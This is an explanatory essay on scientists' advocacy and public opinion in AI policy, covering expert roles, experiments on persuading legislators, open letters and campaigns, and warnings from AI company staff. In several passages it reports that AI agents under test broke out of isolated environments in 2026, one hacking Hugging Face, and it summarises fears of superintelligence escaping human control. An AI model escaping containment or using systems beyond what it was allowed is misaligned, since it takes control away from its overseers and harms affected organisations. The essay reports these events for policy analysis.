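# Public opinion and scientists' advocacy in AI policy debates

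## What counts as scientists' advocacy on AI, and how could it change policy?

Scientists' advocacy on artificial intelligence (AI) means researchers' public or private efforts to get a policy adopted or change a priority. Reporting findings is separate, although the same person often does both. Since 2015, researchers, company staff and public figures have signed open letters, testified to legislatures, resigned, written books and run campaigns about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time). Other researchers and companies have campaigned against these efforts.

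The two sides disagree about which dangers are real, which are urgent, and how to weigh them against the benefits. Some researchers warn of existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. They mainly fear superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks and might pursue goals its makers never intended. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun reply that a machine will have no urge to preserve itself unless somebody programs one in. Others think that immediate harms, such as bias, fraud, job loss and harm to children, deserve the attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that criminals' use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images is well documented, though systematic figures are scarce. From evidence published before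 December 2025, it concluded that AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant ones. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had got out of an isolated software environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. AI also already helps people in healthcare, research and education. Policymakers therefore face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

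### Four roles for scientists

Roger Pielke Jr., an American scholar of science policy, described four ideal types of expert in his book *The Honest Broker*. The types depend on an expert's view of democracy and of the place of science in society. On democracy, Pielke contrasts experts who behave like any other interest group with experts who clarify the choices open to decision-makers, according to a review in *American Scientist*. He gave short definitions of each type in an online series, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*.

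The **pure scientist** does research and stays out of policy. In AI, the closest example is a researcher who thinks research conferences should not get involved in policy. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues against this view. (NeurIPS is the leading AI research conference.) Pielke doubts that pure scientists exist in practice, because funders expect research to be relevant to something.

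The **science arbiter** answers factual questions for decision-makers. The International AI Safety Report comes close to this role, since it summarises evidence for governments and recommends no policy.

The **issue advocate** tries to narrow the policy options, often to one. Researchers who signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems were issue advocates. A researcher who urges a legislature to reject any such limit is also an issue advocate.

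The **honest broker** clarifies or widens the range of options. Pielke compares this role to a travel website, which shows customers where they could go and leaves the decision to them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for this role in 2,664 public comments about AI that businesses, universities, campaign groups and others sent to US federal agencies. Comments from civil-society groups had 2.3 times as many citations as business comments of the same length, and cited a mix of research, law, government documents and websites. Tran and colleagues interpret this as honest brokering, and the businesses' thinner sourcing as issue advocacy. This interpretation is generous to the civil-society groups, because a group can cite many sources in support of a single demand, and the data did not record which options a comment endorsed. A clearer example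 would be a scientist who presents a committee with several options, such as a licensing scheme, a liability rule, a reporting duty and no new law, and explains the likely effects of each.

In the chapter *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke (2007) gave issue advocates "a noble role in any democracy" and criticized only stealth advocacy, in which scientists present a political preference as if they were just reporting or arbitrating facts. These roles describe what scientists do, so one person can move between them. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also signed the 2023 letter. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an article about the report's 2026 edition, he made some remarks as chair and others expressly as an AI researcher. Pielke thinks committees arbitrate and broker better than individuals do, since every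 expert has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant to a policy.

### Three routes to policy

A scientist who wants a policy adopted can advise officials directly, persuade the public and hope that voters press politicians, or put pressure on AI companies and the research profession. Each route involves several steps, and a campaign that succeeds at one step can still fail at the next.

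| Route | What must happen | What would show that it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct advice | The adviser reaches an official with power over the decision | Only people without that power reply or attend |
| Direct advice | The official believes the advice and changes position | The official's position is the same before and after |
| Direct advice | The official gets the decision through | A draft changes but the law or rule does not |
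| Direct advice | The policy outlasts elections, and an agency enforces it | A successor repeals it, or nobody applies it |
| Public pressure | People hear the message and change their view | People who heard it think the same as people who did not |
| Public pressure | They care enough to vote, donate or complain about it | Opinion moves, but votes, donations and complaints do not |
| Public pressure | Politicians notice and act as the campaign wished | Politicians ignore the issue or pass something else |
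| Companies and profession | Executives, staff, investors or conference organisers come to see inaction as wrong or costly | Nobody with control over budgets or releases changes position |
| Companies and profession | The organisation makes a specific commitment | It issues principles with no test, deadline or person in charge |
| Companies and profession | It keeps the commitment when a rival pulls ahead | It rewrites the commitment to avoid delaying a release |

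Direct advice is the easiest of these to test by experiment. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested whether legislators pay attention to it. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021 and randomly varied the content. Some offices received only the organisation's background, some received expert information, and some received a story. One story, described in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the background-only email, and stories raised it by 34%. Engagement meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar, so the experiment measured attention and doesn't show whether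 the emails changed any votes.

In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues tested whether presenting research to officials changes policy, on a subject remote from AI. They randomly invited about half of 1,818 Brazilian mayors who were going to a convention to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality was using such letters 15 to 24 months later by 10 percentage points, from 32% in the control group. This is strong evidence that research can change policy. But reminder letters are cheap and simple, and a mayor has wide power to order them, whereas a law on frontier AI needs a majority and faces organised opposition.

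Scientists don't need to brief every legislator, because advice that convinces one well-placed member can spread to that member's allies. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes research on legislators who joined a new committee mid-term. Their usual allies began to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects.

Party politics also affects whether scientists' advocacy can change policy. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, combines case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois from 2019 to 2022 with a survey of 129 state legislators (a response rate of only about 2%). In those years neither party had a settled position on AI, and both found academics credible. Academics' opportunity to influence policy narrowed as lobbyists coordinated better and AI became tied to issues on which the parties already had positions.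 At the federal level, receptiveness to scientists' concerns can also fade quickly. Bommasani contrasts two US vice-presidents at international AI summits: Kamala Harris spoke in 2023 of addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk", while J. D. Vance said in 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity".

Advocacy that works through the public can fail at more points. Scientists can get a debate going. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) analysed opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers and found preliminary support for the idea that academics, rather than politicians, were steering the AI debate there. Getting readers to act is harder. In an online climate policy experiment with about 6,000 people, *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) found that information about a major US climate law did not by itself change what participants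 did for the cause, but a short fictional story about climate campaigners raised donations to lobbying organisations by 19%. Public support may also not reach legislators evenly. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (CSMaP, 2025) reported that US state legislators respond to constituents and national politicians, and that politically engaged partisans in their own states have a stronger influence. A campaign could therefore persuade the average voter without persuading the people who most influence a legislator's priorities.

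Pressure on companies can bring change without any official's consent. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable. Most such measures are voluntary, and the pace of development gives companies a reason to put speed first, so they are most likely to break a commitment when keeping it would mean losing their lead. Pressure on companies can also lead to law, as a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into legal requirements.

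Researchers can also change their profession's rules. NeurIPS already runs an ethics review of papers. Bommasani wants the conference to also build scientific consensus on AI policy, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. He distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it and agreeing on what it means, and argues that AI researchers have no established process for reaching agreement.

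### Salience, framing, messengers and cues

Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with other issues, as distinct from their opinion on it. A voter may favour strict limits on AI and still choose a candidate based on rent and hospitals. Pollsters most often measure salience by asking for "the most important problem" facing the country. The political science site Good Authority points out that a pandemic or a hot summer can push another subject off the list even if that subject hasn't changed. Asking for the most important "issue" instead barely helps. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) found that the two questions produced strikingly similar answers, which mostly tracked how bad things seemed at the time. A low ranking for AI may therefore mean that voters do not care about it, or only that nothing has gone wrong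 lately.

Framing a subject means choosing which aspect of it to stress, and this choice can change how people judge it. Researchers study framing with survey experiments, in which they randomly assign people different messages so that they can attribute differences in the answers to the messages. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans messages that stressed either AI's environmental benefits or its environmental harms. The positive version made people more optimistic and lowered their support for regulation. But frames do not always matter. The state legislators whom Schiff and Schiff emailed engaged as much with an ethical framing of AI as with one about technological competition.

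A messenger effect is a difference in how persuasive the same message is depending on who delivers it. To measure one, a researcher has to attribute identical statements to different speakers. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reported that voters agreed more with Pope Leo XIV's and Senator Josh Hawley's statements about AI than with the AI investor Marc Andreessen's. That comparison cannot isolate a messenger effect, because agreement also depends on what each statement says.

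In cue-taking, a person adopts the view of a trusted figure or party instead of working one out. The political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope studied this using Donald Trump, who had endorsed both liberal and conservative policies. Many people moved towards a policy when they learned that Trump supported it, whether it was liberal or conservative, according to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?* A later experiment, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, found that on issues that mattered to them personally, respondents were less willing to follow Trump against their party's usual position and more willing to follow him when he agreed with it. Raising the salience of AI could therefore make people less likely to abandon an opinion when their party's leader opposes it, or it could deepen a partisan split once each party has an established position.

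### Why a law that follows a letter is not proof

When an AI law follows a public letter from scientists, it is hard to tell whether the letter caused it. Legislators may already have been drafting the law, an accident or a new product may have prompted both the letter and the law, or another group may have persuaded the legislators. Anyone who credits the letter is claiming that without it the law would have been absent, later or different, which nobody can observe directly. The Brazilian experiment gives an idea of how large the mistake can be. Nearly a third of the control group used reminder letters anyway, so an observer without that group could have credited the briefing with every letter that the attending mayors sent. It is just as easy to overlook influence that advocacy did have, because a campaign may stop a bill or alter one clause, and research can slowly change how people think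 without producing a law.

Randomised experiments deal with rival explanations best, because chance alone decides who receives the message. Their scope is limited, however, because researchers can randomise emails and briefings but not an act of Congress or an open letter that everyone reads about on the same day.

Before-and-after polls are well suited to studying public events of that kind. They are convincing when pollsters ask similar samples the same question shortly before and shortly after the event, and when opinion does not change among people who missed the event or on a comparable subject. A long gap between polls makes it hard to tell what caused a change. The Washington Times (2026) reported an Axios Harris poll in which Republicans and Democrats had viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them. A new administration that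 promotes AI had taken office in between, so the change is consistent with cue-taking, but it is also consistent with a response to two years of other news about AI.

For laws and regulations, the best evidence is often a record of how officials decided, such as successive drafts, meeting logs, testimony, and officials' own accounts. In a method called process tracing, political scientists reconstruct the sequence of decisions and check for evidence of each step that a causal explanation requires. The evidence is strong if a draft lacks a clause, a scientist proposes it, the next draft contains it, and the official responsible explains why it was added.

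An agency's citation of a comment is much weaker evidence that the comment changed policy. Tran and colleagues describe work by Alexander Love on 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to make their rules easier to defend in court. A final rule that matches what a group wanted doesn't prove influence either, since the agency may have wanted the same thing from the start. Many of the AI proposals and requests for information that Tran and colleagues studied have not led to a regulation, so there is no final text to compare with the commenters' requests.

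## What have scientists' open letters and public campaigns on AI asked for?

Two American nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), have organised most of the best-known open letters on AI from outside the industry. The physicist Max Tegmark co-founded FLI in 2014, and the researcher Dan Hendrycks leads CAIS. Between 2015 and 2026, the letters' main request changed from more safety research to a ban on superintelligence. Trade unionists, clergy, conservative activists and celebrities joined the AI researchers who had signed first.

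### Appeals to the research field, 2015 to 2017

FLI circulated its first letter at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and published it on the 12th. The signatories asked researchers to study how to make AI "robust and beneficial". A twelve-page attachment sorted the technical problems into verification (did the engineers build the system right?), validity (did they build the right system?), security, and control (can they still fix a system they built wrong?). It also covered self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and job losses.

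Tegmark wanted a text that people on both sides of the argument over existential risk could sign. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who thought one-sided coverage of the dangers was giving AI a bad name, signed it alongside people who feared superintelligence. The first 150 or so signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the businessman Elon Musk and the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and more than 8,000 people eventually signed.

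The request was inexpensive to meet, and Musk gave FLI $10 million for it that month. By July, FLI had awarded about $7 million, mostly from his gift, to 37 research projects. That was an unusually fast result for an open letter, but Musk already sat on FLI's scientific advisory board and might have given the money without it.

In January 2017 FLI brought more than 100 researchers and other experts to the Asilomar conference centre in California to agree on principles for AI. They kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported. Among other things, participants agreed that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, that superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals, and that systems able to improve or copy themselves need strict controls. More than 5,000 people have signed the principles.

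The 90% rule probably made the principles vaguer, because a deadline, a numerical limit or a named regulator would have given a small minority a reason to vote no. The principles don't define cutting corners, for example, so a company could endorse them and still race its rivals without clearly breaking any principle.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

FLI's best-known letter appeared on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. The signatories asked every AI lab to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted labs and independent experts to write shared safety rules during the pause. They also asked for new regulators, outside audits, tracking of large pools of computing power, and public money for safety research. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, the computer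 scientist Stuart Russell, Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a single sentence. The AI researcher David Krueger had suggested one sentence instead of a letter because he expected it to draw broader agreement. CAIS's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* gives another reason, that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. Hundreds of experts and public figures signed, including more than 100 professors of AI and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the most advanced systems.

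The two texts differ on almost every point that would let an outsider check whether anyone had complied.

| Point | Pause letter (March 2023) | Statement on AI Risk (May 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | "All AI labs", and governments if the labs do not act quickly | Nobody in particular |
| What they should do | "Immediately pause" training | "Mitigating" a risk, by any means |
| Which systems | Those "more powerful than GPT-4" | "AI" in general |
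| For how long | "At least 6 months" | No period, only "a global priority" |
| Which danger | Propaganda, job losses, human obsolescence and loss of control | "Extinction" |
| What it resembles | Technologies that society has held back, such as human cloning | "Pandemics and nuclear war" |
| How to check compliance | See whether any lab trains a stronger model | No agreed test |

The wording affected who signed. Bill Gates declined to sign the pause letter because he doubted that asking one group to pause would solve the problem. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Both men signed the CAIS sentence two months later. Specifying the length of the pause also lost FLI support among people who were more worried about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, refused to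 sign because he considered six months far too short.

The leading companies did not heed the request for a pause, as CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* notes. They invested heavily in larger models instead. Signing even a precise demand did not bind Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023. The letter got wide coverage, and some commentators credited it with making governments treat AI as more urgent. But GPT-4 had come out just before it, so the letter's effect is hard to separate from the product's.

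The CAIS statement did not request a specific action that anyone could refuse. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared it and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". The White House press secretary agreed that the country had to mitigate AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. Neither response committed a government to anything, and the companies whose leaders had signed could keep training stronger models without contradicting the statement. Critics suspected some executives of signing for publicity or to shape regulation in their own favour.

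The sentence was still useful to scientists because it publicly named people who agreed with it. Before May 2023, a researcher who worried about extinction could not easily tell how many prominent colleagues agreed. Afterwards anyone could look up the list of signatories, and a campaigner could tell a legislator that it included the heads of three leading AI companies. The statement also left room for other concerns. Hendrycks named bias, misinformation and cyberattacks as urgent risks, and argued that societies can manage several risks at once.

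### Demands on governments, 2024 to 2025

Later letters asked mainly for government action. Fortune (2024) reported that in September 2024 a group of scientists urged each country to set up an authority that could respond to AI incidents and dangers within its borders. These authorities would cooperate, and in the long term countries would create an international body. The letter came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers.

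On 22 September 2025 the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel peace laureate, announced a "global call for AI red lines" in a speech at the United Nations. Three nonprofits organised it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never do with it, and to enforce the agreement. More than 200 politicians, scientists and other prominent people signed at the start, including ten Nobel laureates and the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

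The organisers set a firm date but suggested possible bans without insisting on any. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* describes their distinction between dangerous uses, such as having AI impersonate a human, and dangerous behaviours, such as an AI system copying itself without human involvement. Not insisting on particular bans made the call easier to sign, because a supporter of a ban on autonomous weapons did not have to agree about self-copying software, but it also left the hardest bargaining to governments.

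The United States, whose participation is indispensable, refused within days. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the country would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. In October 2026, less than three months before the deadline, scientists were still asking for an international body to be set up.

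The Future of Life Institute's short *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

A ban on superintelligence is a clearer request than making extinction risk a priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the 2023 sentence on extinction risk, but they were not among the superintelligence statement's signatories at its launch. This is consistent with the idea that more precise requests attract fewer signatures, although competition between the companies had also intensified since 2023. The statement still leaves out details that the pause letter had. A lab could tell whether its next model would be more powerful than GPT-4, but it cannot say in advance which training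 run will produce superintelligence. The statement also does not specify who should impose the ban or how much agreement counts as a scientific consensus. Since AI researchers are divided, opposing camps could disagree about whether that condition had been met.

More than 700 public figures signed the statement at first. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) soon counted over 50,000 signatures and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. CAIS is itself a campaigner, but the list of names supports its claim. Signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, Steve Bannon (a former strategist to Donald Trump) and Susan Rice (Barack Obama's national security adviser). The statement has gathered at least 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō. That total measures support among members of the public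 who came across the statement, so it is a poor guide to what scientists think.

### From scientists' letters to a wider coalition

The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) was much longer, with 33 principles under five headings: human control, concentration of power, human experience, liberty, and the responsibility of companies. According to the institute, a coalition wrote it in a series of workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it. At least 908 people and 313 organisations have signed it.

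Only one of the 33 principles concerns a ban on superintelligence, with the same two conditions as before. Several others are specific enough to turn into law. One would make companies test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, another would require labels on AI-made content that people could mistake for human work, and a third would impose criminal penalties on executives responsible for catastrophic harm. Some, such as the principle that AI development should create "authentic value", are too vague to enforce.

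A long list of principles helps a coalition because each member can join for a different reason. A parent may care most about manipulative chatbots, a civil libertarian about surveillance, and a computer scientist about systems that resist being shut down. But it is hard to tell from a signature which principles the signatory would fight for. Mustafa Suleyman signed a few months after announcing a team at Microsoft to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence". He may see no conflict, since the declaration allows superintelligence once its conditions are met, but his signature does not show that he would stop work until then.

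Scientists gained access to people they could not easily reach themselves. According to the research described earlier, politically engaged partisans strongly influence American state legislators, and Bannon and Rice have a standing with opposite groups of partisans that Bengio lacks. Support from both parties may also make it harder for either to treat AI safety as its opponents' cause. The benefit is plausible, but no published experiment has isolated the effect of these signatures. Unlike individual signatories, organisations bring members, staff and money for a campaign that lasts longer than a day's news coverage.

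The scientists lost some control over the message. In 2015 FLI's signatories wrote about ending disease and poverty with AI, and asked for research on avoiding the pitfalls. In 2026 Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, called the movement "an immune response to Silicon Valley's reckless race-to-replace humans". That language suits a popular campaign, but researchers who work with AI companies or expect great benefits from AI may find it harder to endorse. Celebrity signatories also draw attention away from the scientists, as in the headline of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), where the prince comes first.

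Allies can also disagree with the scientists' premises. The Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, supported "the spirit" of the declaration's principles in a separate statement and added eight demands, including stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection. It also stressed AI's limitations and rejected the idea that adoption of AI is inevitable. Many of the scientists warn about superintelligence because they expect AI to overcome such limitations. The two groups can campaign together for oversight of companies, but they would probably disagree about how soon machines could do most human work.

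Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns against the power of AI companies, disagrees even more sharply with the scientists over who should decide. It coordinated 142 protests against data centres across 42 US states on 18 July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. The protesters' complaints included electricity bills, noise and water use. Humans First opposes a national or state ban on data centres and wants each community to decide for itself, whereas scientists who fear superintelligence think that one reckless developer anywhere could endanger everyone. Local opposition may still slow data centre construction, so the two campaigns can help each other even though their goals differ.

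Religious leaders played a larger part in a meeting of Nobel laureates near Rome that month. Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration* put attendance at about 200, including AI experts, former heads of state and Catholic prelates. The Center for AI Safety reported that more than 200 participants adopted a declaration, Humanity at the Threshold. They asked for a ban on AI in nuclear decisions and for work towards a coordinated slowdown of AI development, not a halt. Diaz-Maurin (2026) wrote in *AI for peace* that more than a dozen laureates signed a Rome Declaration on AI and nuclear weapons on 16 July. The link to nuclear weapons gave the laureates a familiar precedent and the support of an established disarmament movement. It also tied AI to nuclear disarmament, on which governments have been deadlocked for decades.

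### The scientists' letter of October 2026

Scientists returned to a narrower request after several AI models broke out of test environments in 2026. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a letter about the pace of development. In late September, Hinton and Bengio joined scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic to warn that automating AI research could cause an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported that they urged governments to act.

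On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, again including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter on containment, which means keeping a model under test cut off from outside systems. Reuters (2026) reported in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* that they asked for an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents. They wanted developers to isolate advanced models from external networks at first and to accept independent oversight. They also said developers should adopt strict standards themselves until governments act. The Spanish news agency EFE later counted 420 signatories (*Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo*, CNN Chile).

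In *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Riehl, 2026), David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, said its drafters had talked with people in both AI and computer security and hoped to improve matters after models broke containment. Signatories did not need to believe that AI poses an extinction risk, since the incidents had already happened and an incident register would be useful whatever their cause. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, still did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and do not point to an existential risk.

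Anyone can check whether this request succeeds by seeing whether the body and the register exist. Governments were divided when the letter appeared. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested an international "technology stability board" that would regulate testing and release and collect incident reports, so the letter did not prompt his proposal. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said four days before the letter that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. In the United States, six large technology companies had signed a White House accord in September with voluntary safety measures and no formal means of enforcement. The scientists said voluntary commitments were not enough.

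### A book and two campaign groups

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argue that developers train modern AI systems rather than design them piece by piece, so nobody can choose precisely which goals a system ends up with. In their view, a superintelligence would pursue whatever goals it had acquired, humans would be in its way or made of material it could use, and it would win any conflict. People made aircraft and reactors safer by learning from accidents, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a failure with superintelligence would leave nobody to try again.

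Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, a far stricter demand than FLI's. They suggest international monitoring for anyone who owns more than a set number of AI chips, with a limit as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. Companies train frontier models on many thousands. As a last resort, they would have governments destroy an illegal data centre by force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by their colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others, sets out what a treaty might contain. It proposes halting dangerous advances while people keep access to current, safe AI applications. Officials can examine, amend or reject a draft like this clause by clause, unlike a statement of concern.

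The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list and won endorsements from people outside AI, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry. Reviewers disagreed. In the *Guardian*, David Shariatmadari found the argument clear and its conclusions hard to accept, while in the *New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual. Sales and reviews show that the argument reached far beyond AI research, but people who bought a book with that title may already have been worried.

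PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, organises protests and volunteers. It wants a treaty that pauses the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Its protests have usually been small. In June 2025 about 60 people staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking a public promise about safety testing when it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Two months later, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter making the same complaint, according to *Time* magazine. They could support the complaint without endorsing a pause because it concerned one promise and one product.

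ControlAI, a London nonprofit founded in the same year, concentrates on briefing politicians. The group says it had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians by May 2025. It asked them to support a public statement that recognises the risk of extinction and calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The *Guardian* reported in December 2025 that more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the campaign. This is better evidence of reach than a petition's total, because parliamentarians can speak and vote in a legislature. But the group did not compare them with similar parliamentarians it had not briefed, so some supporters may have already held this opinion.

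## What happens when the warning comes from inside AI companies?

People who work at AI companies know about unreleased models, failed safety tests and arguments over release dates that outside scientists rarely hear about. They also risk their jobs, shares and standing among colleagues when they speak out. But their employers may benefit from the warnings, because saying that a product could be dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and safety rules can burden a small rival more than a market leader.

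### Leaving in order to speak

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, after about a decade there, so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. He said Google had "acted very responsibly". He told the *New York Times* that he had once expected machines to take 30 to 50 years or longer to overtake human intelligence, but no longer thought so.

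Although Hinton was one of AI's most honoured scientists and admired the company he worked for, he did not feel free to give his opinion while employed there. When he did speak out, he revealed no secrets, and at 75 he had less to lose than a mid-career researcher.

Other employees faced legal obstacles. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about AI. In the letter, quoted by The Hill, they complained that "broad confidentiality agreements" kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and that no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them.

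They asked AI companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticising the company over risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted companies to tolerate open criticism as long as it doesn't reveal trade secrets, and to promise not to punish people who go public after other channels fail.

OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, had refused and expected to lose about $1.7 million. OpenAI withdrew the threat in May 2024, after journalists reported it and before the letter appeared, so the press probably deserves more credit than the letter.

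### The staff letter of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic reported that models it was testing had also reached real computer systems. Outside scientists could not have warned about these incidents because they learned of them only when the companies or the affected organisations made them public.

On 28 July, employees of several leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could learn to understand or control it. They added that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...".

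The AI staff who signed the open letter wanted the option to slow down to exist in case it became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thought this explained much of the letter's support, since people could sign without believing that the time had come or holding any particular view of the danger. Comments by OpenAI staff who signed support his explanation. Leo Gao wrote of a "deadly race" that companies could survive only by coordinating a slowdown, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping".

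Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought the signatories had compromised too much to achieve this breadth. He objected that their statement opened with AI's potential to create a better future. If engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapse, he argued, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring.

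The statement had 1,134 signatories on its first day. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Mowshowitz reproduced an early count by Andrew Trask, who compared signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn:

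| Company | Share of employees who signed | Number who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 of about 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 of about 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 of about 10,200 |

These shares are too small to show what most employees think, and many of the people LinkedIn counts do no research. The signatories' seniority is more informative, because chief scientists know how close their companies are to automating research. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories, 267 people, withheld their names, according to a copy of the list posted online in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Some may have wanted to avoid publicity. Others may have feared for their jobs, although two of the main employers had endorsed the statement.

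Not all industry leaders supported the warning. Stan reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, distanced himself the same day from an outlook "filled with doom", although his chief scientist had signed it.

### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

OpenAI acted on its own in August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause had ended by 28 August, when OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time.

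In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a long social media post. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing to build superintelligence first because they trusted no rival to do it responsibly.

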